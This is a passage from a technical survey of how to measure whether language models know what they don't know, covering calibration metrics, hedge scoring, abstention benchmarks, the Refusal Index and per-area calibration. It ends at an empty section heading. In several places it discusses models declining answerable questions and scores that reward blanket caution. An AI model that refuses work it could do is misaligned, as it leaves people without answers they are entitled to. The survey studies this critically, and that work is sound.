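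The tester can plot the error rate against the share of questions answered, keeping the most confident answers at each share, to see how useful the confidence ranking is in practice. For Q, the error rate is zero until the system answers more than 80% of the questions, then rises to 11% at 90% and 20% at 100%. For P, it is about 20% throughout, because every answer has the same confidence and the tester can only drop answers at random. The curve doesn't show what kinds of errors remain among the answers kept.

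### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well someone judges their answers from how good the answers are. Psychologists use it for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone is present. If H is the share of tones that a listener detects and F is the share of silences that the listener mistakes for tones, the listener's sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A listener who detects 84% of tones and mistakes 16% of silences has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

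The listener also rates confidence after each answer. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal listener would need in order to produce the observed match between confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information available for the task, and a lower ratio means they lose some. The ratio should allow fair comparisons between people, or systems, with different accuracy. But *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is independent of task performance and of a general tendency to be confident.

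A more basic difficulty is that the method needs a task with two alternatives. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a study that converted multiple-choice questions into two-way choices to meet this requirement. Open questions have no pair of alternatives like tone and silence. Some researchers use "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but then both halves of the ratio come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Cacioli did this in an early version of the study but later abandoned it because it forces the ratio close to 1 whatever the system does. The same objection applies to Dai and Wang's M-ratios, since their formulas derive both quantities from stated confidence.

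Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

Here H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the stated confidence, and I is how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. P scores 0 because its confidence does not reduce the uncertainty at all, and Q scores 1.

The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at seven randomness settings, producing 224,000 answers. It measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in each answer, so the results describe an internal signal, not confidence the models stated. The table gives metacognitive information at the standard randomness setting for trivia questions from TriviaQA.

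| Model | All questions | Science and technology | Geography | History and politics | Arts and literature | Sports | Pop culture and entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 Base | 0.300 | 0.256 | 0.284 | 0.297 | 0.324 | 0.269 | 0.331 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 0.263 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.244 | 0.314 | 0.350 | 0.345 |
| Mistral | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.303 |
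| Gemma-2 | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 0.127 | 0.275 |

In all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Gemma-2's confidence was more than three times as informative on pop culture as on science, but its overall score of 0.151 does not show this difference. The overall scores predicted how much each model gained from answering only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points for Llama-3 Base, from 47.8% to 74.0%, and by 17.4 points for Gemma-2.

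These figures come from the third version of the paper, published in July 2026, which withdraws the earlier versions' claim that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. That result was largely due to a faulty automatic grader, which often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence and missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its metacognitive information fell from the highest of the four models to the third highest. The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on a second set of questions. The grader still isn't fully reliable. In a check of 630 responses from seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were right. Every measure in this section depends on the grading, because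 a right answer marked wrong looks like a confident error.

### Turning hedges into numbers

To score verbal hedges with these formulas, a tester has to assign them numbers, for example by using what people take the words to mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of human readers into a table of averages that puts "very likely" at 0.853, "somewhat likely" at 0.590 and "not likely" at 0.213. Individual readers disagree a lot, and in one of the underlying studies the middle half placed "likely" anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) relies on a meta-analysis of 35 such expressions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) argues that a fixed list can't cover the variety of ordinary conversation, so it trains a small model on human ratings to convert hedged text into a score.

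Other researchers set the meanings themselves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) spaces its verbal categories evenly between 0 and 1. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases with a probability range for each, such as "likely" for 0.6 to 0.7. This removes the guesswork, but it tests how a model uses a set vocabulary, not how it hedges without one. A model may also depart from the usual meanings of the words. According to earlier research cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models interpret probability words much as people do, but their prior beliefs about a statement distort their interpretation.

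The probability assigned to each hedge can change the calibration result. Suppose a system says "likely" 100 times and is right 72 times. It is perfectly calibrated if "likely" means 0.72, the average in one of the human studies, but underconfident by 7 points if it means 0.65, the middle of the range in the ten-phrase prompt. AUROC stays the same as long as the phrases keep their order, so it is the safer measure for hedges. However, most answers contain no hedge, and the tester must still decide where to place them in that order.

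### The wording of the request and the scale

Asking for a number avoids these problems but creates others. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. With so many ties, a tester can't pick out the half of the answers in which the model is most confident. Smaller models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

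The choice of confidence scale affects the score. When Dai and Wang switched from 0–100 to 0–20, GPT-5.2's average ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05, and the other five models also improved. Dai and Wang also report better M-ratios on the shorter scale, but these are doubtful even apart from Cacioli's objection, because they counted confidence as high when it was above a fixed cut-off. One cut-off was 0.95, which includes any value from 96 to 100 on the long scale but only 20 on the short one.

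The models adapted poorly to unusual scales. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, they still gave values near the top. When it ran from 3 to 38, 21.2% of one model's answers fell clearly outside the range, and all six models still tended to give multiples of five. The wording around the scale seems to matter less, at least in the few variations tried. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference on MMLU. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence barely changed across ten rewordings of the instruction to answer the question.

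### Scoring each area separately

The measure that best shows whether a system flags its real areas of ignorance is Type-2 AUROC, computed separately within each area. The tester also needs the share of errors flagged in each area, because AUROC ignores the level of confidence. A system could rank its answers perfectly while stating more than 90% for all of them, and a user who checks only answers below 70% would then miss every error. If the tester counts confidence below a threshold t as a flag, the measure is

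share of errors flagged = wrong answers with c < t / all wrong answers.

The tester should report the share of right answers flagged alongside it, since a system that flags everything catches all its errors.

None of these measures shows whether a system flags its real areas of ignorance if the tester pools all areas. Suppose all 20 of P's errors fall among 25 questions about details of familiar subjects. P states 80% confidence on those questions and gets 20% of them right, while on the other 75 it states 80% and is always right. Its overall ECE is still 0 because the overconfidence in the first group exactly cancels the underconfidence in the second.

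Pooled AUROC is a poor measure of discrimination within areas because most of the pairs it compares combine answers from different areas. The invented system in the table of four areas had 810 right answers and 190 wrong ones, which make 153,900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Only 30,500 of these pairs, about 20%, come from a single area, and on those the system does no better than chance. Its pooled score of 0.60 is above chance only because of the other 80%, which typically compare a wrong answer about recent events with a right answer about something else. The share of pairs within areas tends to shrink as a test covers more areas. A pooled AUROC of 1, like Q's, guarantees perfect discrimination in every area that has errors, but real systems don't come close to that.

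Scoring by area requires many more questions. The invented system made only 10 errors in 200 questions on medical advice, so each wrong answer appears in a tenth of that area's pairs. A single grading mistake could therefore noticeably change the score.

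## Which questions must a test contain?

Scoring each area separately helps only if the test includes areas where the system's ignorance is hard to see. Suppose a tester asks about an invented scientist, the winner of an election that hasn't happened yet, and a riddle with no solution. Each question contains an obvious clue that the system can't know the answer. A system can pass without any information about its own knowledge, by learning to reply "I have no record of that" when a name looks strange and "nobody can know that" when the question is about the future.

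### Tests made of announced gaps

Early tests consisted largely of such questions. In 2023, Yin and colleagues published SelfAware, which mixed ordinary questions with ones that nobody can answer, such as open scientific problems and matters of taste. They detected doubt by comparing a model's reply with stock sentences that express uncertainty. A model could do well by recognising a type of question and replying with a similar phrase.

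*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with false premises, missing details, unknown answers and outdated information. The models often answered anyway, and larger ones were little better. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem before answering, reduced abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often detect that a problem can't be solved but don't abstain. Questions about easily named gaps can therefore expose some systems' failure to flag ignorance, but passing a test made up of them is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

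A test that contains only unanswerable questions is even weaker. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a 100-question test in which the right response is always to abstain, and any output that begins with the word ABSTAIN counts as correct. A program that always prints that word would score 100%. A test can detect excessive caution only if it includes answerable questions. In a separate 50-question test, the instructions that eliminated false answers from two GPT-4o models also made them decline 10% of the questions they should have answered.

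Questions about obscure facts are harder to pass by repeating a learned disclaimer. They use real names and have real answers, which one model may know and another may not. A model that declines all of them withholds the answers it knows, and a model that attempts all of them makes false claims.

A test also needs questions that look ordinary, because a test made of invented names would miss failures like the one in *SciPredict*. *SciPredict* asked models and human experts to predict the results of scientific experiments. Nothing in such a question indicates whether the result is predictable. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and the experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they judged infeasible to about 80% on those they judged most feasible. The models were right only about 20% of the time even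 when they stated very high confidence and judged the question highly feasible.

### EHQ-3000

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ)*, combine announced gaps with obscure facts. Their benchmark, EHQ-3000, has 750 questions of each of four types:

- invented entities, such as people, places and scientific concepts that don't exist
- real events after the model's training cutoff
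- obscure but true facts, for example about local geography or minor sports
- documents with one value blacked out, followed by a question about that value.

A program labels each response as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unhedged right answer or an unhedged wrong answer. The last of these is a confident error. If r is the share of unhedged right answers and w the share of confident errors, the score has three parts:

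restraint = 1 − r − w

avoidance of confident errors = 1 − w

calibration = 1 − ECE, measured on unhedged answers only

score = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration.

The researchers ran 14 models in August 2026, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. This excluded two newer Gemini models, whose reasoning can't be disabled. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. The table shows eight of the models.

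| Model | Abstained or hedged | Unhedged and right | Unhedged and wrong | Calibration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.9% | 3.7% | 39.4% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
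| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 12.7% | 49.7% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Claude 5 Sonnet came first even though it made more confident errors than the older Claude models, because its stated confidence was much better calibrated. It fell to fourth when the researchers weighted the four question types equally in the calibration part. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best calibration of all 14 models but answered almost three quarters of the questions without hedging, and most of those answers were wrong.

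The score heavily favours caution. A system that declined 2,999 of the questions and answered the remaining one correctly with 100% confidence would score almost exactly 1, well above every real model, while being useless. Şenol and colleagues recognise this and say the score should be read alongside performance on answerable questions.

### Are models worse at spotting gaps in their own knowledge?

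The average score was 0.679 on documents with a missing value and 0.395 on obscure facts, the lowest of the four types. One possible explanation is that models notice when a document is missing information but not when they lack the knowledge themselves.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Models gave unhedged right answers to 23.6% of the questions about obscure facts, and the restraint part of the score penalizes these exactly as it does confident errors. This lowers the score on obscure facts by 0.30 × 0.236 = 0.071 points. The blacked-out documents carry no such penalty, because an unhedged answer there can never count as right. Removing this penalty raises the score on obscure facts to 0.466, which still leaves three quarters of the difference.

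What matters more is how often the models stated falsehoods without a hedge. The formula for the score can be rearranged to give

w = (0.75 − 0.30r − score + 0.25 × calibration) / 0.75.

Since calibration lies between 0 and 1, the average scores put limits on w. Between 38% and 71% of responses on obscure facts were confident errors, compared with 9% to 43% on blacked-out documents. If calibration was equally good on both types, confident errors were 28 percentage points more common on obscure facts. The tempting conclusion therefore probably holds, though the penalty for right answers exaggerates it.

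Models' scores on invented entities ran from 0.106 to 0.932. By the same calculation, the lowest-scoring model made confident errors on at least 86% of these questions, and the highest-scoring model on at most 9%. So announced gaps are still hard for some models.

All these percentages depend on the program that labelled the responses, and it was not very accurate. Two people independently labelled 560 responses, 40 from each model, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.913 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The program's kappa with the final human labels was only 0.414, and it was particularly poor at recognising hedges. Its kappa rose to 0.667 when the task was only to separate abstentions and hedges from unhedged answers.

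On average, the program underestimated restraint by 14 percentage points and overestimated confident errors by 15, so the true rates of confident error are probably lower than the ranges above. If the program missed more hedges on obscure facts than on documents, it also created some of the difference between the two. The program understated restraint less for Claude models than for the others, by 11.6 points, which helped the Claude models in the ranking. With human labels, the same four Claude models still took the top four places, but in a different order.

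### Self-knowledge or a habit of declining

Models that scored well on invented entities also tended to score well on later events and obscure facts, with pairwise correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 across the 14 models. Scores on these three types had correlations of −0.21 to 0.02 with scores on the blacked-out documents, although with so few models the true values could be quite different.

The correlations could mean either that some models can detect the limits of their knowledge, which helps with all three types, or just that some models decline more often when a question looks unfamiliar. The high rank of Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest Claude model in the test, is some reason to take the second explanation seriously. It flagged 86% of the questions and gave unhedged right answers to only 3%, so it may have declined some questions it could have answered.

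Answerable control questions would help separate the two explanations. A tester could pair each invented institute with a real one, each later event with a similar event from before the cutoff, and each obscure fact with a common one. A model that declines to answer out of habit would decline many of the controls too.

EHQ-3000 has such controls only for the documents. The researchers restored the missing value in 259 of them and asked again. Models held back on 96.6% of the versions with a gap, answered 99.2% of the complete versions correctly, and did both in 95.8% of cases. This is good evidence that, at least on these documents, they weren't declining regardless of whether the value was there. But the 259 seem to have been easier than the rest, since an average score of 0.679 over all 750 is possible only if models held back on at most 90.5% of them.

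### The same question with and without its answer

For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers. Each question has two versions with identical wording but different options. The control includes the right answer, and the other version, called answer-absent, has a wrong answer in its place. Both include the option "I abstain from answering". Because the question itself doesn't change, a model can't pass by reacting to a strange name or a recent date.

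The eight models answered each version three times. The last column below, calculated from the published results, shows how often a model was right when it chose an answer and the right one was available.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer absent | Right when it answered, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
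| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Astra and Fable 5.1, after correction for the number of tests. If a test contained only questions with the right answer removed, Sonnet 5 would look far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Sonnet abstained on 51.0% of them and Gemini on 10.3%. The controls show that nearly all of this difference comes from how often the two models abstain in general.

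Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was present. That is too harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain even then. Astra abstained most, but when it answered, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with 58% for Sol. This suggests that Astra mainly declined questions it was likely to get wrong.

Astra was worse at noticing that an answer was missing. When the right answer was among the options, Astra chose it in about 34% of its responses. Removing that answer raised abstention by only 11 points, so Astra seems to have chosen a wrong option in roughly two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have been right. The wrong options may have been hard to reject, since the researchers made many of them by changing a number or the direction of an effect.

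It is also unclear how well these results carry over to open questions, which users ask more often than multiple-choice ones. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that models were especially overconfident on reasoning questions that called for a short answer, and suggests that the multiple-choice format itself may make models less confident.

### Recent facts without the usual clues

Recent events are the easiest gap to name, but a tester can hide the clues that make them recognisable. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) does this with *Minecraft*, a video game that regularly gains new items and rules. It uses 700 answerable questions written from wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, and 300 unanswerable ones written from pages created later. A model could use its own knowledge and, in some conditions, passages retrieved from the older pages.

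The researchers used the same procedure to produce answerable and unanswerable questions. A language model wrote a short scene from the game, a search found a related wiki passage, and the model turned a fact from that passage into a question. The researchers removed questions that contained a month, a year, or words such as "new" or "recently". They also compared three language models as question writers and chose the one whose two kinds of question were hardest to tell apart by wording.

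One question describes a player riding a horse and asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The game's wiki first documented this item in July 2025. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages it had been given did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B gave a made-up value of 8, when the right answer is 4. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and therefore provided 0 points.

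Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's response a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention. The distinction matters for any test built on invented entities, because a model that says "no such thing exists" about every unfamiliar name is right each time and gets full marks. Here the item is real, so the same habit produces a false claim.

Across 27 models, correct abstention had no significant link to either size or release date. Without retrieved passages, turning on step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models where it could be switched on or off, by 14 percentage points on average. In most of the lost abstentions, the model denied the question's premise instead, so the result changes if premise denials count as abstentions.

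Retrieving five passages from the older pages raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Letting the model request more passages then significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (from 68.5% to 69.3%). Ordinary-looking detail also made the gaps harder to notice. When the researchers removed the opening scene and left only the question, correct abstention rose in all ten models tested.

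*DECLINECRAFT* is closer to ordinary use than the Arctic test because the model really lacks the information, but its controls are less exact because the answerable and unanswerable questions concern different facts. The model may still recognize that it lacks the information from a new item's unfamiliar name, even without a date beside it.

### Would the declined answers have been wrong?

A test with real facts must still decide how to score an abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge across many fields, uses the formula

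index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

where abstentions and partly right answers count only in the total. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a system that declines everything gets 0. This removes the reward for guessing when an answer is more likely wrong than right, but it can also reward random caution. A system that answers 100 questions and gets 40 right scores −20. If it declines half of them at random, it will get about 20 right and 30 wrong, which raises its score to −10 although it has learned nothing about its own errors.

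The results of *KGHaluBench* (2026), a set of questions about real entities, are open to a similar doubt. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.80% of the questions acceptably, but Llama gave false answers to 30.00% and Gemma to 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. The paper treats the two models as equally knowledgeable, which is true only if Llama could not have answered the questions it declined. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and these percentages don't show how many of those they could have answered.

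Developers' published figures have the same gap. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini but got almost as many answers right. If the two models know about the same amount, the newer one mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, but the published percentages aren't enough to confirm that.

A tester can check directly whether a model knows the answer to a question it declined by asking again and requiring an answer. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* to build a measure called the Refusal Index. The model first answers or declines each question. The tester then repeats the declined questions, telling the model it must answer, and grades the new answers.

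The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting that question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if declining is unrelated to error. A tester sees only one response per question, not the underlying chances, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from four counts: declined and wrong, declined and right, answered and wrong, answered and right. They assume that the tendencies to decline and to err are linked in the same way as two variables with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ. They find the ρ that best fits the counts and convert it:

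Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions, then gets 50 wrong when it answers all 100. If declining were unrelated to error, it would get about 25 of the declined questions wrong, and the index would be 0. If it gets 40 of them wrong, ρ is about 0.81 and the index is about 0.80.

A measure of self-knowledge shouldn't change much when a prompt only makes a model more cautious. Pan and colleagues tested this with prompts that encouraged five models to decline more or less often. On a scale that adjusts for the size of each measure, the score normally used with SimpleQA changed by 0.54 on average, and the Refusal Index by 0.07. The 0.07 understates how much the index moved, because increases in some models cancelled decreases in others. Regardless of direction, the index changed by 0.18 on average and by 0.42 for Gemma 3 12B, but it was still the steadiest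 measure they compared.

As with pooled AUROC, a model can raise its score on the index by declining whole subjects that are hard, so a tester should calculate the index within each area. The index also requires questions with real answers, because a forced answer about an invented scientist's birthday can't be checked against a true one. This is another reason to include obscure facts. Pan and colleagues had to add questions from Wikipedia to two sets of unanswerable questions before they could calculate the index.

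### Errors in the answers and the grading

Every test assumes that its answer key is right. Mistakes in the key are especially harmful when the tester is looking for confident errors. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, but 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. About 28 or 29 of the system's right answers will count as errors, in addition to its 50 real ones. More than a third of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the key, which the system had no reason to flag. This share grows as the system gets more accurate. A tester should therefore check every apparent confident error against an independent source before counting it.

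Some answer keys are checked more carefully than others. For EHQ-3000, Şenol and colleagues report that one person reviewed all 1,500 questions about later events and obscure facts, and a second person reviewed a fifth of them. Wilcox and colleagues used language models to write the Arctic questions and check the answers. No expert reviewed even a sample, and the error rate is unknown. If some options marked wrong are actually correct, a model that chose one did not make an error.

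Unanswerable questions can be faulty too. Thakur and colleagues read all of theirs and discarded 21 that mentioned things missing from the game, such as steel, or described impossible events. They kept questions that a player could answer by analogy, such as whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. They think the model should abstain on these because nothing it has read establishes the answer. A hedged guess would arguably be more useful to the player.

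*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses questions on which sources disagree and accepts more than one answer. For Mother Teresa's date of birth, it accepts both 26 and 27 August 1910, because some sources give the date of her baptism. If the answer key had only one date, a model that had learned the other would appear confidently wrong.

Grading can add errors too. Cacioli found that a faulty grader reversed the ranking of some models. Human graders don't always agree closely enough to serve as a standard. In *DECLINECRAFT*, an automatic judge matched the majority of three people on 96% of 70 responses when deciding whether a model had abstained, denied the premise or attempted an answer. Judging whether an attempted answer was right was harder. Agreement between people was only 0.42 on a version of Cohen's kappa that allows for partly right answers, lower than the 0.66 between people and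 the automatic judges.

Technical faults can also look like ignorance. While running EHQ-3000, the researchers found that the provider had cut off a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers mid-sentence. The labelling program treated the fragments as answers, which put the model last. On a more generous reading of the fragments, the model would have ranked sixth. The researchers left it out of the ranking, but a tester who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the problem.

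Finally, a test can lose its value once its questions are public. Anyone can download EHQ-3000 with its answers, and its developers warn that training on it contaminates later results. A model trained on leaked questions about obscure facts can at least learn those facts, but leaked questions about invented entities can teach it to decline those names while it remains just as likely to make things up about others. Thakur and colleagues check for leaks by asking models the unanswerable questions without any retrieved passages. A model that often gets them right has probably seen the newer pages. They can also generate new questions as the game changes, so a model can't rely on having memorised the old ones.

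## Can good average calibration hide areas where the flags fail?

Even a test with the right questions can mislead if the tester reports only an average, as system P's perfect ECE showed. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a perfectly calibrated system could be underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations to mathematical papers. As an invented example, suppose a system answers 100 questions of each kind and states 80% confidence every time.

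| Area | Questions | Stated confidence | Right | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 100 | 80% | 98% | −18 points |
| Citations | 100 | 80% | 62% | +18 points |
| Both | 200 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is zero over all 200 answers but 0.18 in each area. The overall gap is the average of the two area gaps, weighted by the number of questions, so a small area can have a gap much larger than 0.18 without anyone noticing. With 1,000 questions about capitals and 100 about citations, 5 points of underconfidence on capitals would cancel 50 points of overconfidence on citations.

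ECE does reveal the problem if the two areas fall in different confidence bins. If the system stated 85% for capitals and 75% for citations, the overall gap would still be zero, but ECE with ten bins would be 0.13.

### Opposite errors in real systems

Some of this cancelling appears in results from real models. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, which tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test. But all except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

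ffrench-Constant and colleagues broke the gap between confidence and accuracy down by type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on recalling single words from books, yet slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Its caution went to the questions whose wording gives the gap away.

Language is another way to divide a test. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which reads confidence from models' internal workings, reports that English-centred models such as Llama 3 stayed calibrated only in English.

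Khan and Misri (2026) give an example in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. Their model, Laya, reads a text and a list of options, such as categories for a customer's complaint, and gives each option a probability. On 270 questions with twelve options, its average confidence was 94.7%, but its accuracy was only 72.2%. On 681 questions with three to five options, it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 63.3% and an accuracy of 68.7%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073 over all 1,065 questions, but averaged 0.143 over the four groups of questions.

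Khan and Misri tried sharpening or softening all the probabilities by the same factor, but this made calibration worse, raising overall ECE to 0.173, because the two large groups needed opposite changes. They also looked for a confidence threshold above which about 10% of the answers would be wrong. A single threshold let Laya answer only 6.9% of the questions, while a separate threshold for each group let it answer 45.4%, with 10.3% of those answers wrong. A language model produced both the questions and their answer key, so the exact figures may not carry over to real complaints.

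### Thirty-three models on six groups of subjects

Those comparisons concern calibration. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, examined whether discrimination also varies by area by testing 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 250 in each of six subject groups. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli then calculated Type-2 AUROC, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, within each group.

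| Group | Average AUROC, 33 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.889 | 17 of 165 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.619 | 11 of 172 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.754 | 15 of 150 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 0.623 | 6 of 160 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.485 | 7 of 171 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.573 | 6 of 163 |

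Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was useless for picking out its errors in natural science, but a user who saw only its overall AUROC of 0.712 would not suspect this.

In the averages over all 33 models, the top and bottom places are fairly reliable. When Cacioli repeatedly redrew the questions at random from the original set, applied subjects came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each placed in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The order in between could easily be due to chance, as could the lead of applied subjects over factual recall.

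Difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way. The models were least accurate on applied subjects (82.8%) and most accurate on the humanities (92.2%). Cacioli suggests, though the study didn't test this, that questions about law, medicine or accounting often depend on a specific fact that a model either has or lacks, while on a formal problem a model can reach a wrong answer through plausible steps.

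Confidence was most informative in the group that includes medicine, where chatbots give many standard warnings. This is some evidence that the doubts they express about professional subjects aren't just routine. But the group combines several subjects, so a model that is worse at law than at medicine would also score above chance if it simply reported lower confidence on all law questions.

### What a handful of errors can support

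The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro in natural science is much weaker than it looks because it depends on seven errors. The run also covered only 981 of the 1,500 questions. Cacioli gives a 95% interval of 0.470 to 0.497 for this score and concludes that the difference from applied subjects isn't sampling noise.

That interval is suspiciously narrow for seven errors, probably because the model gave its highest confidence to all seven and to nearly all of the 164 right answers. If five of the right answers had lower confidence, AUROC would be ½ × 159/164 = 0.485, which matches the published value. Resampling the same seven errors would then never produce an error with lower confidence, so the interval leaves out the main source of uncertainty. Even if the model gave lower confidence to a third of its science errors overall, a sample of seven would include none of those about 6% of the time. An eighth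 error with lower confidence than every right answer would have raised AUROC to 0.55.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread of all 33 models. The most extreme of many noisy results is usually exaggerated, so a new set of questions would probably show a smaller spread.

The same problem affects most single-model results in the study. The 198 combinations of model and group had a median of 20 errors, and 28 had fewer than ten. The median 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, twice the difference between the best and worst groups on average. Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of errors, so halving it would take about 80 errors. At 20 errors in 250 questions, that means 1,000 questions per area. Testing whether a more accurate system flags its errors takes more questions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 8 of its 250 formal reasoning questions wrong, so it would need about 2,500.

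Cacioli split the questions into random halves and compared each model's six scores between them, to check whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses was stable. The median correlation was about 0.16, so the pattern in one half barely predicted the pattern in the other. Overall AUROC was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves across models. A user therefore can't rely on these data to identify the subjects where a particular model is bad at flagging answers that may be wrong.

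Rerunning the same questions doesn't solve this. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 0.818 on the humanities, based on three errors. Three months later, it scored 0.792 on the same questions, based on two errors. The rerun suggests that the model behaves consistently on those questions, but not that the questions represent the humanities.

The groups are also somewhat arbitrary. Cacioli found that scores for two subjects in the same group were no more alike across models than scores for subjects from different groups, with an average correlation of 0.173 in both cases. If the groups reflected real differences in how well models judge their answers, subjects in the same group should have had more similar scores.

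Random variation can only push calibration error up, and the effect is larger in small areas. In Khan and Misri's simulations, a perfectly calibrated model could score an ECE of about 0.05 by chance on 681 questions and 0.20 on 25. Their average of 0.143 over four groups is somewhat inflated, since two of the groups were within the range of chance. A tester who divides a test into many small areas will find apparent failures in a system that has none. Before calling an area miscalibrated, the tester should compare its ECE with what chance would produce on the same number of questions.

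### A false finding from missing numbers

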